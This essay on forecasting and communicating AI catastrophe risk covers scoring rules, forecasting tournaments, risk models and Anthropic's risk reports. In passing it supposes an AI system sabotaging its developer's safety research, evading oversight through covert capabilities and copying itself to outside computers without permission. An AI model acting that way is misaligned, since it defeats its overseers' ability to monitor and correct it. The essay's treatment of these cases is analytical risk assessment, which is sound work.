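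How well a forecast of rare events can be tested depends on how many of those events happen, or should have happened. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes this point about forecasts of extremes such as large financial losses, where the real sample size is the number of outcomes beyond the forecast limit. It also shows that for one common measure, the average loss in the worst cases, no test can prove that a less cautious forecaster is better without an assumption about how bad losses can get. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) shows more generally that proper scoring rules may fail to distinguish two forecasts, however much they differ in how they treat extreme values.

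Earthquake researchers work within these limits. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates between 2,000 and 20,000 forecasts of events with a 0.1% chance, so between 2 and 20 earthquakes would be expected. It then calculates how often a score would separate two competing forecasts, and recommends doing this before looking at real data. Organisers of a proposed AI forecasting tournament could use a similar check to find out whether they had enough questions.

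Simulated worlds offer another way to test forecasts of rare events, because researchers can replay the same situation many times and count how often something happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on such worlds. The rare events had an average true probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model overestimated, and none did better than a constant forecast of 5%. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. If the same bias affects forecasts of real catastrophes, the AI models' figure of 0.47% for a catastrophe by 2030 is too high. Nobody knows whether it does, because the simulated worlds have simple rules and researchers can't replay the real world to count how often AI causes extinction.

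Estimates of the risk of AI extinction are hard to test mainly because there are no comparable events. With a few hundred similar dangers whose outcomes were known, ordinary methods would show that a forecaster was wrong to give each a 1% chance when the true chance was 1 in a million. A forecaster's record on other risks may not help, because it isn't clear that someone who exaggerates the risk of an earthquake or a coup is likely to exaggerate the risk of AI extinction.

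Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. They specify in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which may be well above its middle. Reporting the average doesn't exaggerate the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 1 in a million, which averages to about 1%. If she faces a hundred such dangers and her beliefs are right, about one disaster will happen, so she should use 1% in planning.

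### Who has to justify what

The last premise would matter even if the forecasts were better. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a belief is disputed and someone could reasonably disagree with it, governments should not use it to justify restricting what citizens may do. They discuss several reasons why forecasters might overestimate AI risk, such as that worried people tend to join the field. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it because, they say, high estimates are the ones people use to argue for restrictions.

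This is a defensible rule about the burden of proof, but we can't use it to estimate how large the risk is. A government that decides not to restrict AI is also acting on a belief about the risk, and citizens would be harmed if that belief were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. A commenter on the essay asked how the two could be confident of this after arguing that nobody can make such forecasts reliably.

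They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Taken strictly, the requirement that a policy help even if the risk is negligible rules out any measure, however cheap, whose only benefit is to reduce existential risk.

A less strict test asks how likely the disaster must be before a policy is worth its cost:

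**break-even probability = cost of the policy / (loss from the disaster × share of the risk removed)**

Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth the money if the disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening. Someone who puts the chance at 0.4% would oppose the rule and someone who puts it at 3% would support it, so the government has to decide whom to believe. If the rule cost $100 million, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both would support it. An unreliable probability can therefore be good enough for deciding on a cheap policy even when it is useless for deciding on an expensive one.

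The formula also needs the share of the risk that the policy removes, which a p(doom) doesn't provide. Another reader of the essay pointed out that for asteroids we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, and then subtract the effect of a plan to deflect them. AI risk has no such starting point. People create the danger, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

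Forecasts of what would happen under different policies would be more useful than the probability of a single outcome. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that decision makers struggle to use such a probability because they also need to know why the outcome might happen and what would change it. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now preparing a new test.

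### Forecasts of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy, because researchers can check them. But they warn that the milestones may mean less than they seem to. For example, they agreed with Metaculus's forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

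Results are now available for 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On three language model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

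| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | The same |
| 421 survey respondents, around the start of 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same | Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
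| The same | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The survey results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the expert panel's results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI came close to the level the panel expected for the end of the year while the panel's survey was still open.

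In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Even in summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

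These forecasts were often too narrow as well as too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which one result fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

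The errors went in both directions. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. The respondents in Epoch AI's survey, most of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2040, forecast most benchmarks well. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

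Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute extrapolated from them statistically.

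Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It said the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024, although they do better in teams. It also suspected that some AI systems were copying betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices available to it.

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by running new contests between its professionals and AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to be statistically significant. People still took the top four individual places.

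This is strong evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events well. It is weaker evidence that AI can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe well, because AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as people have, and the models in simulated worlds overestimated rare events. Underestimating progress would tend to make their catastrophe estimates too low, while overestimating rare events would make them too high. Nobody has measured either error for catastrophe questions, so we can't say which is larger.

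### From AI progress to catastrophe

In the tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on four questions about AI progress, and they also put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher. The four results are weaker evidence that the experts are also right about AI risk than they appear, because a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain all of them. If the questions were independent, the outcomes would have been about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters', but if they amount to one question, the ratio is only about 2.5.

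The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes giving more weight to the long-range predictions of people who do well on AI milestones. On current evidence, the result of this weighting would depend heavily on which questions the organisers counted.

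Progress is also only part of what people disagree about. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass people by 2050 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, which makes her overall estimate 0.2%. A worried colleague says 60% and 30%, which makes 18%, or 90 times as much. If AI does surpass people and both accept that it has, the sceptic's estimate rises fivefold to 1% and her colleague's rises to 30%. They are still 30 times apart, and benchmark scores don't measure whether people can keep such AI under control.

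Some questions bear more directly on that disagreement. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. But the rating was the company's own judgement about what its models could help people do, and a dangerous ability can exist for years without causing a disaster.

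The tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have underestimated AI progress again, but the two groups could still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence will kill anyone.

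## Ways to present AI risk estimates

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before the questions due in 2030 have answers, and those answers may not settle how dangerous AI is. Researchers who publish estimates before then can choose a format that doesn't overstate what they know, but every format has a drawback. Some avoid false precision but can't be scored for accuracy, and others describe the uncertainty so fully that few people could repeat them correctly.

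### Ranges around a personal probability

Suppose a researcher says the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is "between 2% and 20%". She could mean any of the following:

- Most of her colleagues' estimates fall in that range.
- She ran a survey, and its average might have fallen anywhere in that range if other people had answered.
- She has a best estimate, but more evidence or thought could move it anywhere in that range.
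- She has no best estimate, because the evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others.

Unless she says which she means, many readers will assume the true risk almost certainly lies between 2% and 20%.

Saying how much an estimate might change can help readers. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who calculated a 19% chance of doom but told her audience not to pay much attention to the figure because she might change it the next day. Lewis, who objected to rounding, recommends giving the exact estimate and saying how much it is likely to change. A range of possible future estimates still implies a single number today. If Grace thought a year of study was equally likely to leave her at 2% or 36%, she should say 19% now, because that is the average.

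Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can have no best estimate at all. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that she can't. He imagines someone who hears about two bets on the same claim, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both wins $5 whatever happens. If p is the probability of the claim, then

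**expected gain from the first bet = 15 − 25p**

**expected gain from the second bet = 25p − 10**

The first bet is worth taking if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so a person with any single probability will want at least one of them. Someone who believes only that the probability is "between 10% and 80%" might refuse the first because it would be a bad bet at 80%, and the second because it would be a bad bet at 10%. By refusing both, she would turn down a certain $5.

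A defender of ranges could tell her to judge the two bets as one plan. Elga answers that once she has refused the first bet, she faces the same choice as someone who only heard about the second. If that person may refuse the second bet, she may too.

James Joyce, another philosopher, defended ranges the same year. He argued that anyone who gives a single number is assuming more than the evidence supports. Suppose someone has a hundred coins from a hundred unfamiliar mints, any of which may make badly biased coins. If she gives each coin a 50% chance of heads and treats the coins as unrelated, she has to be about 95% sure that between 40 and 60 of them will land heads, even though she knows nothing about the mints. She could avoid this confident prediction by assuming that the mints may share a bias, but then she would need exact probabilities for that too, and she has no evidence for those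 either.

Joyce's view has a practical drawback, because a range sometimes doesn't settle what to do. If every probability in the range favours the same policy, an official can act on it. Otherwise somebody has to decide how much weight to give each end, and the researcher is probably better placed to do this than the official. A range with no central figure also lets readers choose the end they like, so a campaigner can quote "up to 20%" and a company "as little as 2%". Readers may also trust it somewhat less, as people did when van der Bles and colleagues gave them a range without a central number. So even a researcher who agrees with Joyce has reason to publish a central estimate and label the range around it.

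### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expresses many of its findings in words, but it defines them.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

A scale like this rules out phrases such as "could kill us all", which fit almost any probability. It also avoids false precision, because an author who writes "unlikely" does not claim to know whether the chance is 15% or 20%.

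But readers bring their own definitions to these terms. In a 2014 study across 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, so people took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentence included the number beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". A table of definitions elsewhere in the report helped much less.

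With AI catastrophes, this misreading would usually exaggerate the danger, because most published estimates are well below 50%. If an author writes "very unlikely" for a risk of 1% and a reader takes it to mean 15%, the reader's estimate is 15 times the author's.

The climate panel's scale is also too coarse for very low probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover both the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for human extinction from AI and the 1 in 15 million that the public gave when asked for odds. The first estimate is 57,000 times higher than the second, and a government might reasonably spend a great deal on a risk of the first size and nothing on one of the second.

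The panel's separate scale for confidence is worth copying. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree, so an author can write that something is unlikely and also that the evidence for this is poor.

### Fan charts and scenarios

A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank of England introduced one for inflation in 1996. Inflation should fall within the darkest central band 30% of the time and within all the bands together 90% of the time. The chart avoids the false precision of a single line, and anyone can later check it by counting how often inflation stayed within the bands.

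Charles Manski praised these charts as an example for other official bodies. But in April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request and advised it to drop them. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention. The shading in a fan chart shows how uncertain the Bank is, but not whether it fears an oil shock or rising wages, or what it would do about either.

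Bernanke recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast, and the Bank has moved in that direction. In May 2025, it published one scenario in which weaker demand brought inflation down and another in which inflation was more persistent. Such scenarios explain the risks much better than a shaded band can, but nobody can calculate their coverage if they have no probabilities attached. British ministers' mistakes during the pandemic also suggest that some readers will treat a scenario as a forecast.

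Fan charts suit some AI forecasts, such as the length of the software tasks AI will be able to complete in each of the next three years. They are a poor fit for a catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. A researcher can draw a curve showing the probability of the catastrophe happening by each date, but a band around that curve would be as ambiguous as "between 2% and 20%".

### Risk models built from causal steps

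Engineers who estimate the chance of a nuclear accident break it into events that would have to happen first. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposed doing the same for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
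2. Describe each scenario with four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate these factors for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of the total harm.

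Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value for each factor, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results can support a statement such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

Someone who multiplies single best guesses gets a very different picture. Suppose a researcher is estimating the chance that an AI system sabotages its developer's safety research and thereby causes a catastrophe. The system has to attempt the sabotage, the developer has to miss it, and the missed sabotage has to lead to disaster. For each step, given the ones before it, her middle guess is 10%, but she considers 2% and 50% just as plausible. Multiplying the middle guesses gives

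**0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%**

or 1 in 1,000. But with three possible values for each of three steps, there are 27 equally likely combinations.

| Overall probability | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 1 |
| 0.004% | 3 |
| 0.02% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 6 |
| 2.5% | 3 |
| 12.5% | 1 |

Only about a quarter of the combinations give 0.1%, and four of the 27 give 2.5% or more. The average is 0.88%, almost nine times the result from the middle guesses, because changing a 10% to 50% raises the result far more than changing it to 2% lowers it. She could have found the average by multiplying the means for the three steps, each 20.7%, but that would not have shown the spread.

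The table assumes that errors in the three steps are independent. That may be wrong, since a system capable enough to attempt sabotage may also be good at hiding it. If the estimates for the three steps are always all low, all middling or all high, the average rises to 4.2%, which is 42 times the original answer. A modeller who ignores such links can therefore understate a risk badly even if experts gave her honest ranges. Murray and colleagues represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams of which events depend on which, and these can include such links if the modellers know about them.

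*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It broke each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and used two cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators. For one of the nine models, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

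The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the damage per attack) than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A 40% chance of success can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas AI could multiply the number of attackers by 2 or by 200. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the more capable AI systems that policymakers most need to plan for.

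Recruiting experts for all nine models would have taken a lot of time, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those from human experts but lower estimates for quantities, and they were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. One human expert checked the simulated values for implausible answers. If the language models were overprecise, as many human forecasters are, their estimates would make the final ranges too narrow, which might make the results look more trustworthy.

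In seven of the nine scenarios, the models indicated that the AI available at the time already increased the total risk. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can find out where they disagree, which is hard with a word like "significant". They add that numbers are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the yearly damage figures barely change, the modellers know they have to revise it.

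That advantage is smaller for catastrophes, which don't have yearly figures. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it most on cybercrime, where attackers, attempts and losses already exist. They also say it may not suit diffuse harms such as the disruption of labour markets. And a causal model includes only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of, so the simulation's uncertainty range won't account for any that are missing.

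### Asking whether the risk crosses a threshold

Many arguments about p(doom) are unnecessary because the answer wouldn't change what anyone should do. Aryeh Englander, a researcher whom Marcus quotes, says that "we only really care" about such a number "as it relates to specific decisions". A government could therefore ask only whether the risk is above a policy's break-even point, instead of asking for a probability.

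Suppose five experts put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.3%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 30%, and officials have worked out the break-even probability for each of three measures.

| Measure | Worth its cost if the risk is above | Experts who think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious AI incidents | 0.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Outside evaluators must approve each powerful model | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| Governments halt the training of more powerful models | 25% | 1 of 5 |

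The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, but the experts agree about incident reports and can limit their debate to the other two measures. The format also divides the work sensibly between AI researchers, who may know little about what a policy costs, and officials, who may know little about how AI systems fail.

Other industries use fixed thresholds. In American aviation, according to Murray and colleagues, failures that would prevent an aircraft from safely flying on and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates from component tests and records of millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable data, so an expert's answer of "above 3%" still rests on judgement. This may even be harder to notice in a yes-or-no answer, which contains no suspiciously exact number.

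It can also hide how close an estimate is to a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

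The public statement may well have been true. But suppose a company's central estimate is 1.9, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.4. Then there is a 40% chance that the real factor is above two. The company could report this estimate as "not yet" or as "a 40% chance that we already have", and most readers would draw very different conclusions from the two. Anyone who reports on a threshold should give the probability of being over it.

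Thresholds also work only if they stay fixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for AI that automates research and for biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new wording on research acceptable. But he expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to disregard it. A company could have good reasons to change a threshold, since early ones were guesses. Outsiders will find those reasons more convincing if the company gives them before its models approach the threshold.

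### Ratings of "low" and "very low"

AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned AI actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026, Anthropic was describing the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

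A verbal rating such as "very low" avoids false precision, and a company can give one when it has no credible way to calculate a probability. But the risk can change while the rating stays the same. In April, Anthropic had to add a phrase because the risk had risen but was still "very low". A reader who saw only the rating would have missed the increase.

The change in August is also hard to interpret because the new label could mean that the danger had grown, that Anthropic trusted its evidence less, or both. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that its arguments pointed to a very low risk, but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. A separate confidence scale like the climate panel's would have let Anthropic report the level of risk and its confidence in the evidence separately.

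Its overall rating also depends on many other verbal judgements. Anthropic supports the rating with eight main claims, including that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to evade oversight) and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". If the conclusion needed all eight claims to be true, and each independently had a 95% chance, the chance that all eight held would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities did, so they aren't independent. That makes it more likely that all eight are true, but it also means that a single mistake could undermine most of the argument.

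The same report considers eight routes by which misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doubts that ruling out these routes would rule out all others. The developers chose precautions with these eight in mind, so unlisted routes may be more dangerous.

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and relied entirely on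 Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Their reasons are more useful than the rating. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If that is right, the rating could go out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives. If another company gave the same rating because better training had made its models safe, that rating should stay accurate for longer.

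METR had raised a similar objection earlier in the year. Anthropic had rated the risk from AI that automates research as "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar employees could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

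In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the investigators were competent. Trade secrets limit what can be published, and few officials have time to read the evidence. But other scientists can read it, and an official who has only a rating could find out whether those scientists think the rating is justified.

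### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 10%"

Most of these formats can be combined in a few sentences. Ruth, the imaginary researcher who could honestly give several different figures for her p(doom), might tell a journalist that it is 10%. She could write this instead:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI by the end of 2036, meaning that AI systems are acting against the wishes of every major government and nobody can stop them. The figure allows for the precautions I expect. I would say 8% if I knew developers would take serious precautions, and 12% if I knew they wouldn't. The estimate is my judgement, based on a 40% chance that someone builds AI better than humans at almost everything by then, and a 25% chance that we lose control if they do. Colleagues I asked mostly said between 1% and 30%, and another year of study could easily move me to 4% or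 20%. If someone builds such AI by the end of 2030, I will raise my estimate to 25%. If nobody has, I will lower it to 9%. I also think there is a 15% chance that, before the end of 2027, a leading AI company reports that one of its models copied itself to outside computers without permission and ran there for more than a day.

A reader can check whether the parts fit together. Ruth thinks there is an 8% chance that someone builds such AI by the end of 2030, so her two possible future estimates should average out to her present one:

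**0.08 × 25% + 0.92 × 8.7% ≈ 10%**

Weighted by their probabilities, her two possible future estimates average to her current 10%. If she planned to raise her estimate to 25% in one case and keep it at 10% in the other, today's estimate would be too low. The calculation also shows that four quiet years should reassure her only slightly, while early success in building such AI should alarm her a great deal.

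She explains that the range from 1% to 30% describes her colleagues' views, and that the range from 4% to 20% describes how far she might change her own mind. Somebody who disagrees with her can also find out why. For example, a sceptic who accepts the 25% but thinks there is only a 4% chance of such AI by 2036 would arrive at 1%. The two of them could then discuss the pace of AI progress rather than the overall risk.

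The forecast about 2027 is the only part that anyone can score soon. One answer is very little evidence of whether Ruth is calibrated, but if she attached five such questions to a new estimate each year, she would have 50 scored forecasts after ten years. The 2022 tournament suggests that a good record on such questions would still be weak evidence about the 10%. Scoring them would at least expose a forecaster who was wildly overconfident about how AI systems behave.

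### Headlines, attention and understatement

Ruth's statement is about 200 words long, and a headline has room for perhaps ten. Journalists altered almost every part of Hubinger's much shorter claim, and a longer statement gives them more to leave out.

She can limit the damage by writing the short version herself: "a 10% chance that humanity loses control of AI by 2036, in one researcher's judgement". The event and the date are next to the number, so they are harder for an editor to separate from it. It also helps that 10% is her overall estimate. If she had led with her 12% estimate, which assumes no serious precautions, a headline that left out the assumption would have exaggerated her view. No experiment has tested whether journalists keep this kind of wording, but researchers could easily run one by sending them differently worded press releases.

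Another objection is that careful estimates will get less attention than bolder ones. If one researcher says "10%, though it could be anywhere from 4% to 20%" and another says "99.99%", reporters may quote the second. The experiments in which intervals made advice slightly more persuasive weaken this objection somewhat, but the participants, unlike reporters, had no commercial reason to prefer a striking number. A researcher who wants officials to rely on her work for years also gains more from a record that holds up than from a day of headlines.

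The most serious objection is that presenting estimates cautiously may make a real danger sound small. An official who reads that an estimate is subjective, uncertain and disputed may decide to ignore it. Marcus thinks this would be a mistake. He points out that nobody can calculate the chance of a biological catastrophe with much precision either, and that this is no reason to neglect precautions.

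Some hedges do understate danger. A researcher who believes the risk is 50% but says "10%" to sound reasonable misreports her view just as much as one who exaggerates. Vague words can have the same effect if readers take "could" to mean "probably won't". But a full account of the uncertainty often raises the estimate, so publishing only best guesses can understate the danger too. In the sabotage example, the middle guesses gave 0.1%, and including the uncertainty raised the average to 0.88%, or to 4.2% if the estimates for the three steps rose and fell together.
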